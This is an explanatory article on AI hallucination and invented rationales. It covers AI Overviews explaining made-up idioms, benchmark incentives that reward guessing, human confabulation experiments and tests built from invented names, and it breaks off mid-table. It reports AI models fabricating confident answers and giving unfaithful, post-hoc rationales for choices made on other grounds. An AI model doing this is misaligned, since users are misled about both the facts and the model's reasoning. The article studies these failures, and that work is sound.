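# Invented explanations in confident AI errors: how common they are, whom they persuade, and whether they reveal the error

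## What the claim says and what would show it to be true

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines, learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Much of what they produce is correct, but some of it is wrong or made up, and a wrong answer often comes with a supposed reason why it is right. Such reasons might be a sign of error. They might also appear in right and wrong answers alike, in which case they would reveal very little about whether an answer is wrong.

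For example, in April 2025 internet users discovered that they could type any phrase into Google, add the word "meaning", and get an explanation from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. One of them, Greg Jenner, tried "You can't lick a badger twice", which is not a real saying. According to the reply, which Tangermann quotes in *You Can't Lick a Badger Twice*, the idiom means that "you can't trick or deceive someone a second time", and a person who has already fallen for a trick is unlikely to fall for it again.

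The meaning is the answer, and the remark about wary victims is the rationale, the part of a reply that explains how or why. This rationale does little more than restate the answer. Other replies went further. AI Overviews attributed "peanut butter platform heels" to a scientific experiment that used peanut butter to show how diamonds form under pressure. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reports that the explanation for "You can't golf without a fish" identified the fish as the golf ball because of its shape. Rationales like these are mechanistic, meaning that they name a cause, a process or an origin rather than cite a source or repeat the answer in other words.

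Willison (2025) reproduced a longer example, a reply explaining the invented saying "A swan won't prevent a hurricane". The reply first gave a general meaning (some events are too powerful for anyone to stop), then a word-by-word breakdown in which the swan symbolized something small and harmless and the hurricane something overwhelming. It ended with links to two unrelated web pages.

These readings are plausible, and a person who had to guess what the badger saying meant might well guess the same. The error is treating the phrase as an established idiom. In a statement printed in Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025), Google attributed the replies to "false premise" searches and to "data voids", subjects with little information on the web, and announced changes to keep AI Overviews from appearing in these cases.

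The badger example is limited as evidence. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, argues from earlier viral examples that people who type such queries want something funny to talk about, not information, and advises researchers against using the replies to motivate their work. Also, users posted the absurd results and nobody counted the searches that went well, so the example illustrates a pattern but doesn't show how common it is. Measuring that requires systematic tests with invented items, such as the fake Persian idioms in *FFE-Hallu* (2026).

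### Hallucination, fabrication, confabulation

Such output is usually called hallucination. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) defines hallucination as false information that a language model outputs, which includes both arithmetic slips and imaginary institutions. A fabricated answer is a narrower category, in which the content has no basis in the model's training data, its sources or the world. In one example from the paper, a Claude model expanded the acronym PGGB as "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", a body that does not exist.

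Confabulation comes from medicine. The review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the term to Korsakoff's descriptions of amnesic patients, and credits Bonhoeffer with distinguishing, in 1901, a type that fills a gap in memory. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes a patient of this type, Henry, who has frontal brain damage. Henry puts the length of his marriage at four months, when it has lasted thirty years. When someone asks how he can have four children after four months, he replies that they are adopted, and that is false as well. The four months are the wrong answer and the adoption is its rationale. Henry believes both. (He needed a challenge before he produced the rationale, which the search summaries did not.)

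In the broad sense, to confabulate is to sincerely give a false account to fill a gap. Bortolotti prefers "ill-grounded" to "false", because someone without access to the evidence may still be right by luck. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) apply the term to language models in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, but they see a likeness only in behaviour and write that the mechanisms are fundamentally different. For a model, "sincere" can therefore mean little more than not intending to deceive.

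Computer scientists often use "confabulation" more strictly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve the word for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right variant of a protein as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes names a wrong one. If the badger reply were the same on every search, it would be a confabulation only in the broad sense. A popular misconception that a model has learned from its training data is not a confabulation in either sense.

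"Confident error" is ambiguous too. It can mean a wrong answer worded without a hedge, or a wrong answer to which the model assigns high probability, and the two don't always coincide. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July (or 7 March, if it ignored the prompt's request to put the day first), then 15 June, then 1 January. All three answers were wrong and worded without a hedge, but their variation suggests that no single date had much probability.

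### Four claims and the evidence each needs

The claim that AI backs up its mistakes with invented explanations can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The claim may be that fabricated answers usually include a rationale. Testing this frequency claim requires collecting fabricated answers and counting how many include one, and correct answers are not needed. The wording of the question matters, because a search ending in "meaning" is practically a request for an explanation. The birthday prompt was a request for only a day and month, and the fabricated answers to it included no rationale.

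A much stronger claim is that rationales are more common in wrong answers than in right ones, or are of a different kind. Only then would a rationale be a signature of error, meaning evidence that an answer is wrong. Fabricated answers alone cannot show this, however many are collected. The researcher needs right and wrong answers from the same model under the same instructions, and the questions should be of similar difficulty, since hard questions may draw both longer explanations and more mistakes. The badger case has no such comparison group, and a search for the meaning of a real proverb is likely to produce a reply of the same form.

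The claim about trust is that a rationale makes readers more willing to accept an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Testing this claim requires experiments in which people see right and wrong answers, some with a rationale and some without, and the researcher records which they accept. Experiments on people who read AI explanations have this form. Accepting a wrong AI answer is called overreliance. A rationale persuades through its plausibility, meaning how convincing a reader finds it, and a false rationale can be very plausible.

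The last claim is that checking the rationale exposes the error. To support this claim, a check has to catch more errors than looking at the answer alone would, without flagging too many right answers. It isn't enough that some rationales look silly in hindsight. One such check looks at rationale consistency, the agreement between a rationale and its answer, or among several rationales that a model produces for the same question. The April 2025 examples are mixed evidence. A golf ball isn't shaped like a fish, so anyone who examines that rationale has reason to be suspicious. The badger reply gives no such reason, since people who have been fooled often do become wary. Android Authority found a better clue when it tried phrases it had invented. The search results that explained a phrase also reported no match for its exact wording. This clue comes from checking whether the saying exists,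 without using the rationale.

### How much a signature could reveal

Rationales can be common among wrong answers without being a signature of error. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and includes a rationale with 90% of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones. Then 180 wrong answers and 640 right ones have a rationale, so the chance that an answer with a rationale is wrong is 180/820, or about 22%. That is only two percentage points higher than the 20% error rate across all answers.

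If instead only 30% of the right answers carry a rationale, then 180 wrong answers and 240 right ones have one, and the chance of error given a rationale is 180/420, or 43%. The wrong answers are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the right answers, which an anecdote about a mistake leaves out.

| Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers with a rationale | Right answers with a rationale | Chance of error if a rationale is present | Chance of error if none is present | AUROC |
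|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% | 0.55 |
| 20% | 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% | 0.80 |
| 2% | 90% | 30% | 6% | 0.3% | 0.80 |

These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. In the last row, errors are so rare that even a good signature, which triples the odds of error as in the row above, leaves about 94% of the answers with a rationale correct. In the top row, the absence of a rationale is more informative than its presence because so few answers lack one.

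The last column gives AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the standard measure for error detectors. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, or equivalently, that the detector ranks the wrong answer as more suspect. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For a detector that only checks whether a rationale is present, ties count as half, so AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates. Rates of 90% and 80% give 0.55, barely better than guessing. AUROC does not depend on the share of answers that are wrong, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but also means that it does not give the probability that a particular answer is false.

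### True reasons and faithful reasons

So far a bad rationale has meant a false one, but a rationale can also be bad because it misreports where the answer came from. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated rationale reports what actually produced the answer. It is independent of truth, as Bortolotti shows with two imaginary shoppers adapted from a psychology experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson.

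Sylvia and Roberto each choose from four identical pairs of stockings. Both take the pair on the right and say they chose it because it was the brightest. Sylvia did choose it because she believed that, so her explanation is faithful, although the belief is false. Roberto chose it because of its position, without being aware of this, so his explanation is both unfaithful and false. If the right-hand pair really were the brightest, Roberto would be correct about the stockings, but his explanation would still be unfaithful because brightness had nothing to do with his choice. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* likewise allows that a confabulated memory may be wholly true, but only by accident.

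The same can happen with a model. If a model picked option A in a multiple-choice test because A is often the correct letter, and then gave a sound textbook argument for A, the argument would be true but unfaithful. This is post-hoc rationalisation, which means giving reasons for an answer that was chosen on other grounds. Fact-checking the argument would not reveal the unfaithfulness. One would have to change the suspected cause, for instance by shuffling the options, and see whether the model kept choosing A without ever mentioning the letter in its reasons.

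How much unfaithfulness matters depends on what the rationale is for. Bortolotti adds another shopper, Swati, who also picks by position but thinks she is being asked for good reasons for her choice rather than its causes. Her reply still fails, because the pairs do not differ in brightness, but she did not mean it as a report on her own mind. The rationales in AI Overviews resemble Swati's. They give reasons to believe the answer, and if those reasons are good, a reader loses little when the model reached the answer another way. Unfaithfulness matters more in a chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before their final answer, because people tend to read it as a record of how the model reached that answer.

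### Why models guess at all

Language models fabricate answers largely because of how they are trained. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that a model first learns to predict the next word in text that is not labeled true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns. No pattern lets a model work out a pet's birthday, so a model that has not seen the date can only produce something that looks like a date.

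Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They compare writing valid answers with the easier task of sorting possible answers into valid and invalid. Any language model can be used as a sorter by counting an answer as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The theorem shows that the model's error rate when it writes answers is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts them, minus some correction terms. These terms are small when possible wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match actual frequencies. A more concrete bound applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. The result does not make fabrication inevitable, because a model can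 avoid error by answering "I don't know".

Later stages of training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the other gave partial credit at most. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. With *t* at 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so a model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points if it answers, and does better to abstain.

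Some figures support the diagnosis. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI reports that its o4-mini model abstained on 1% of questions and was wrong on 75%, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and was wrong on 26%. Their accuracy was 24% and 22%, so ranking them by accuracy alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead despite its making almost three times as many errors. The models may differ in more than their willingness to abstain, however. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence by testing a change in the incentive itself. Moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

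All this explains why models guess, but it explains less well why they attach reasons to their guesses. Under right-or-wrong grading, a wrong date scores the same with or without an explanation. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got invented titles with years and universities but no rationale. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes another pressure, which comes from training on human ratings. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and models learn to supply them. Raters may well also like answers that come with reasons, but their preference for confidence doesn't show that they do.

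## Psychology experiments on inventing and hearing explanations

Decades before chatbots existed, psychologists asked whether people prefer claims that come with reasons. They also studied how people come to give false reasons and whether those reasons sound different from true ones. The experiments are relevant here because the readers of AI answers are people, and because some of the experiments compare true reasons with false ones, which the badger example does not. They are not evidence about how language models work, since people and models differ in too many ways.

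### Reasons for choices that had other causes

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the experiment on which Bortolotti's imaginary shoppers are based. Interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested that position had influenced the choice, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried look.

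In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Word pairs like this one doubled how often students gave the target word (here "Tide"), from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. As a group, they left out a cause. But about half of those who gave a target word would presumably have given it anyway, so "my mother uses Tide" may have been the true reason for some of them, and the experiment can't show which ones.

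People also said they had been influenced by things that had made no difference. In one experiment, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some of them read versions without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description thought it had added to the impact.

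Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for the reasons behind a choice judge what would plausibly cause that kind of choice, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may only be applying the rule that people enjoy parties when they like the guests.

If people use shared rules to explain their own judgments, an outsider who knows those rules should give the same reasons. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with women who read a job applicant's file, in which five details varied, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant's intelligence, likability, sympathy and flexibility, and estimated how much each detail had affected each judgment. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed what the effects would be. The two sets of estimates correlated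 between 0.77 and 0.99. The readers' estimates were accurate for intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94 with the actual effects, but inaccurate for the other three judgments, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11.

In Nisbett and Wilson's account, people produce true and false reasons in the same way. A false reason is a plausible rule applied where it doesn't hold, so its wording may not reveal that it is false.

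The account has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. The stockings' position may have been only one of several causes of a choice, and some shoppers may have denied its influence to avoid looking silly. Critics also disputed the statistics of the job-applicant study. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that the stockings experiment tests whether people know what caused their decision, when the proper object of introspection is the process of deciding.

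Newer evidence suggests that people often do know how they chose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between rental homes, or between films, that differed in nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who were paid to work out the weights from a participant's choices did worse than the participants, which is evidence against the view that people know no more about their reasons than an outsider does. Of 147 decision scientists whom the researchers asked to predict the correlation, only three expected it to be as high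 as 0.80.

The two sets of findings can be reconciled. The homes differed in listed attributes that anyone would think of as reasons, and participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, but hardly anyone would consider that an item's position on a table might affect their choice. People seem to report a cause accurately when it is visible and plausible, and to substitute a plausible one when the real cause is neither.

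Patients with a divided brain are the most famous case of such substitution. To control severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the bundle of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Afterwards each hemisphere receives only what appears on the opposite side of the visual field, and in most people only the left hemisphere can speak. In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe a patient, P.S., whose left hemisphere saw a chicken claw while the right saw a snowy scene. From a set of pictures, P.S. pointed to a chicken with the right hand and to a shovel with the left, which the right hemisphere controls. When the experimenters asked why, P.S. replied that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

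The snow almost certainly prompted the choice of the shovel, but the speaking half of the brain had not seen the snow. It had seen the hand point, and it supplied a reason that fitted. Gazzaniga called this capacity "the interpreter". In this case, unlike in the stockings experiment, the cause of one particular answer is known. But only a handful of such patients took part in these experiments, all with a long history of epilepsy, so the case shows that a brain can invent a reason in this way, but not how often healthy people do.

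### Reasons for choices that people did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 healthy participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over a photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. On three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, so participants were asked to explain a choice they had not made.

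Participants objected immediately in only 46 of the 354 trials in which the photographs were swapped, or 13%. The figure rose to at most 26% when it included swaps that participants claimed in later interviews to have noticed. In the remaining trials, they accepted the wrong photograph and explained why they had chosen it. Some of their reasons fit only the wrong face, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman mentioned dark hair. Others fit only the original, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness.

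The effect also occurs with tastes and smells, not only faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) had people choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the contents of the containers, then asked people to taste or smell their choice again and explain it. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

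The swapped trials allow a direct test of whether invented reasons differ from ordinary ones. Raters who didn't know which trials were swapped scored the 2005 explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between swapped and ordinary trials on any of the three. The explanations were also about equally long, and people were no more likely to laugh or to have nothing to say after a swap. People did reflect more on their own motives after a swap, but in only 5% of the swapped reports, so this one difference is of little use to a listener.

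Raters might miss subtler differences, so Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, analysed the wording of a new set of explanations. After removing the swaps that participants had noticed, they had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. About half were short. For the others, the experimenter encouraged participants to keep talking for up to a minute, hoping this would make any difference clearer. The table gives some results for the long explanations.

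| Frequency per 100 words | Real choice | Swapped choice | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges such as "perhaps" or "I think" | 3.6 | 3.9 | 0.44 |
| Filled pauses | 4.8 | 5.4 | 0.23 |
| First-person pronouns | 4.7 | 5.3 | 0.19 |
| Nouns | 8.9 | 7.8 | 0.02 |
| Positive adjectives | 4.7 | 3.7 | 0.02 |

Only the last two differences reached statistical significance. Both are plausible, because people might well have more and nicer things to say about a face they really preferred. But neither difference appeared in the short explanations or in those from 2005. The researchers made 47 such comparisons on the new explanations, and at the usual 5% threshold one would expect two or three to be significant by chance alone.

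Even if the differences are real, they are small. The published test statistics convert to an AUROC of about 0.60 for both nouns and positive adjectives, compared with 0.5 for guessing. First-person pronouns, which liars tend to use less, did not help, perhaps because the participants were not lying.

This comparison is the closest human equivalent to a test for a signature of invention, and the result is essentially negative. However, it leaves open whether a faithful report would sound different. An explanation of a swapped choice cannot be faithful (unless traces of the original choice survive in it), but an explanation of a real choice isn't necessarily faithful either. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people invent many of those as well, so the two sets may sound alike because both are largely invented.

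A more basic objection is that people may notice the swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured participants' pupils in a computer version of the experiment, because pupils widen with surprise. Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the participant reported a swap, and participants often said afterwards that they had noticed swaps without mentioning them. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people are reluctant to speak up rather than blind to their choices. Some of their comparisons rest on few people, as only 11 participants in the first experiment had usable data for swaps they had not reported at the time. Still, the finding casts doubt on the claim that the reasons are confabulations, since someone who knows the photograph is wrong and explains the choice anyway is being polite or playing along rather than sincere.

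The difference matters less to a listener, because the explanations sounded the same in either case and the mismatch showed in the pupils. Rieznik and colleagues (2017), in *A Massive Experiment on Choice Blindness in Political Decisions*, found another sign when they altered people's answers to political questions in Argentina. Participants were less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they did not detect the change. An invented reason may therefore come with measurable signs that don't appear in its wording, but finding them takes a separate measurement, such as a confidence rating, which an ordinary reader doesn't have.

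### Explaining something makes people believe it

People in these experiments may also have come to prefer the photograph in their hand by the time they explain it. Johansson and colleagues describe a computer version in *Change blindness to choice blindness*, and its results fit this explanation. Twenty students rated both faces for attractiveness right after choosing one. When the computer had swapped the faces without their noticing, they gave the higher rating to the face they had just rejected in 67% of cases. Later they correctly remembered their original choice for only 33% of those pairs, compared with 92% of the pairs the computer had left alone.

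The same thing can happen to political opinions. *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* describes a two-day experiment in which people received altered versions of their own answers. Their views shifted towards the false answers and had not shifted back a week later. The shift was largest among people who had been free to explain the false answers at length. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) also found lasting changes in two experiments, the first with 140 participants. They attribute these changes partly to the reasons people invented. The effect has limits, since Rieznik and colleagues saw no change in how people in Argentina intended to vote.

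*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross, 1980) tested whether people keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was invented. Participants read two case histories of firefighters. In one version the successful firefighter liked taking risks and the unsuccessful one was cautious, and in the other the reverse was true. The experimenters then revealed that the cases were fictitious and that other participants had read the opposite. Participants still believed in the relationship they had read about. In a further experiment, some participants wrote an explanation of the relationship before learning that the cases were invented, and their beliefs survived better than those of participants who had not written one.

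A person might reason that firefighters need to be bold enough to enter a burning building, and learning that a case history is fictitious does not refute that reasoning. But people who had read the other version found it just as easy to explain why caution makes a good firefighter. How easily people thought of a reason therefore did not indicate which relationship, if either, was true.

Derek Koehler reviewed many experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). In one type, people read the case history of a psychiatric patient and explain why the patient might later have committed suicide, for example, or run for political office. They know that the event is hypothetical, but afterwards they consider it more likely. Koehler proposes that to explain a hypothesis, people temporarily assume that it is true. This assumption affects how they see the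 problem, what evidence they look for and how they interpret it, and the effect persists after the task ends. If so, explaining why the opposite might be true should help, and studies in the review found that it reduces or removes the added confidence.

People don't have to produce the explanation themselves. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), asked one group of people for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people within the year. Another group estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second group gave the higher estimates, although every flood of the second kind is also a flood of the first kind. In symbols, with *F* for the flood and *E* for the earthquake, the probability that both occur is

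P(*E* and *F*) = P(*F*) × P(*E* given *F*).

The last factor cannot exceed 1, so adding the earthquake cannot raise the probability. Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in US-Soviet relations than another group gave to the break alone.

Like a mechanistic rationale, the detail in these scenarios explains how the event would come about. Adding it makes a scenario more plausible but less probable. A motive has the same effect. People who read about a businessman under police investigation thought it more likely that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee.

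Part of the effect may come from how people understand the question. When both versions appear side by side, people may take "a flood" to mean a flood without an earthquake. This common objection doesn't explain the results for floods or for forecasters, because each person saw only one version. How the question is asked also matters. In a question about heart attacks and age, about two-thirds of people made the error when they estimated percentages, but only a quarter did when Tversky and Kahneman asked how many out of 100 men fell into each group.

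A rationale with independent support, such as a record of an actual earthquake, can justify more confidence in the flood. The rule does not mean that a rationale always makes an answer less likely to be true, because it compares the answer alone with the same answer plus a further claim. An unsupported cause gives no reason for more confidence, but people seem to treat it as if it did.

### Hearing a reason that explains nothing

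In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz tested how little information a reason needs to contain to persuade people. An experimenter with either 5 or 20 pages to copy asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. The experimenter gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which applies to anyone using a photocopier. The table shows how many people agreed.

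| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for the small request, but no better than giving no reason for the large request. Langer and colleagues concluded that when little is at stake, people respond to the form of a reason without examining its content.

Popular accounts often quote the 93% and leave out the second row and the size of the groups. Only 15 people heard the small request without a reason and 15 heard it with the empty one, so the gap between 60% and 93% is five people. An exact test of those two groups alone gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.08, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. *Mindlessness or Mindfulness* (Valerie Folkes, 1985) found that people at photocopiers do pay attention to the content of a reason. They were less willing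 to give way to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt ill. Doing someone a favour at a photocopier is also different from believing what they say.

Experiments on scientific explanations come closer to measuring belief. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good or bad explanation. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble setting aside their own knowledge when they judge someone else's. The bad one, that people make more mistakes when they judge the knowledge of others, only restated the finding. Some participants saw these explanations with an added remark that brain scans pointed to circuitry in the frontal lobes. The remark was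 irrelevant because it identified where something happens in the brain without explaining why.

People with no training in neuroscience could tell good explanations from bad ones, but the irrelevant remark made bad explanations much more satisfying to them. It raised the average rating of bad explanations from clearly negative to about the middle of the scale, and had little effect on ratings of good ones. Students who had taken an introductory course in cognitive neuroscience were as susceptible at the end of the semester as at the start. Experts in the field rated bad explanations no higher when they included the remark, and rated good explanations lower.

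Weisberg, Jordan Taylor and Emily Hopkins tested whether the neuroscience remark makes an explanation more satisfying only by making it longer. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015), they report that length raised satisfaction, but neuroscience also raised it independently of length. When participants had to choose between a good and a bad explanation, they usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain. Pictures of the brain seem to matter less than words. Robert Michael and colleagues ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people for *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013), and found that adding a brain scan to an article had little or no effect on whether readers believed its conclusion.

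*The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2016) found that the appeal of irrelevant neuroscience is one case of a more general preference. Participants read good and bad explanations of findings in several sciences, from physics to social science. Some explanations included irrelevant information from a more fundamental level, meaning smaller parts or more basic processes, such as chemistry for a biological finding or neuroscience for a psychological one. Participants preferred these explanations, even though the added information did not help explain the finding.

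This finding matters especially for mechanistic rationales, because many of them name smaller parts and underlying processes. The claim that peanut butter platform heels come from an experiment on diamonds and pressure does the same. However, these studies measured how satisfied people were with explanations of real findings. They did not test whether an irrelevant detail would lead people to accept a false finding, which experiments with AI explanations must test.

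### When a bad explanation fails to persuade

The photocopier results suggest that people scrutinize a reason more when accepting it inconveniences them. Letting someone copy 20 pages first means a longer wait than letting them copy five. But the evidence is a single small experiment, and people refused the 20-page request more often whatever the reason. Even the real reason succeeded only 42% of the time.

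Expertise also helps, but it seems to take a lot. In the experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, one semester of neuroscience made no difference, while the experts who resisted the irrelevant remarks had advanced training in the field the remarks came from. Most people who read an explanation of something unfamiliar are in the novices' position, since an expert would probably not have needed the explanation.

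A third protection takes effort but no prior knowledge. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. Their ratings fell after they wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work, and fell further after they tried to answer a diagnostic question, such as how to pick a cylinder lock. The initial overestimate, which Rozenblit and Keil call the illusion of explanatory depth, was much weaker or absent for other kinds of knowledge, including the capitals of countries, the plots of films and procedures such as baking. People usually notice at once when they don't know a capital, but having seen a zipper's parts move can make them feel that they understand it.

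This does not necessarily contradict the experiments in which explaining something strengthened belief in it, because the tasks and ratings differed. Participants in the firefighter study explained why a relationship might hold, and any plausible reason would do. Those who had to describe a lock needed every step from the key to the bolt, so a missing step was hard to overlook. They rated how well they understood something, whereas participants in the firefighter study rated whether a claim was true. A drop in rated understanding need not lower belief in a claim.

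Trying to explain a political policy can make people less confident that they understand it without changing their opinion of it. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain in detail how policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions would work. Participants then rated their own understanding lower and took more moderate positions on the policies. Listing reasons for a position did not moderate it. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the work in three preregistered studies, published in 2021 as *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. Participants again found that they understood the policies less well than they had thought, but they kept their opinions.

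## Tests that ask models to explain things that do not exist

The experiments with swapped photographs worked because the experimenters knew which reasons participants must have invented. Researchers can be nearly as certain with a language model if they ask it about something that doesn't exist. If nobody has ever used the term "entermolecule chemistry", any account of where the name came from must be false, and researchers can mark it wrong without fact-checking.

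Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, call the right answer to a question about something that does not exist "fixed by construction". In orthodontics, their field, the alternative is to ask experts, and experts disagree. In an earlier comparison of chatbots, the three orthodontists who set the standard agreed only moderately with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

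### Invented names

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a test built from 62,411 invented names. Of these, 36,901 are technical terms and the rest are "entities", meaning particular events, places or works. A program makes the terms by cutting up real words and joining the pieces, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words of a real term with these invented words, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". It makes the entities by taking phrases that recur in real names, such as "Methods in" for conferences, and attaching rarer phrases to them, as in "Methods in Intelligent Human".

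To check that the names were new, Jung and Gonen searched for each one in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers, books and code. They discarded every name that had an exact match. Two people then rated a sample of the invented names alongside rare real ones. They rated the invented terms about as plausible and specific as real terms, but the invented entities as less specific than real ones.

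Jung and Gonen count any information about an invented concept as a hallucination by definition. This is too strict for an invented term like "levamisole dermatitis", because a name can be missing from Dolma and still mean something. Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, and a doctor would take the phrase to mean skin inflammation caused by the drug.

Some of the questions presuppose that the invented term exists, such as "When was X first introduced?", while others leave that open, such as "Does the term X actually exist?" A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply abstained. Abstaining includes refusing, expressing doubt, asking for context, and guessing at a meaning from the parts of the name while making clear that it is a guess. The remaining replies treat the invented thing as real, so they are fabricated answers.

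Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training) were tested on the whole set. On average, they fabricated answers to 16.2% of the questions about whether something existed, about 22% of those about its date, about 29% of those about its place, and 33.4% of those about what it meant. Across all four kinds of question, Gemma 3 12B fabricated 73% of its answers, while Llama 3.1 8B fabricated only 7%. Gemma placed the invented "Delta Air train crash" in a town in New York and gave the disaster a second name.

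Jung and Gonen tested more models on samples of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities. The table gives the share of fabricated answers for some of these models.

| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Entities: does it exist? | Entities: what does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 7% | 8% |
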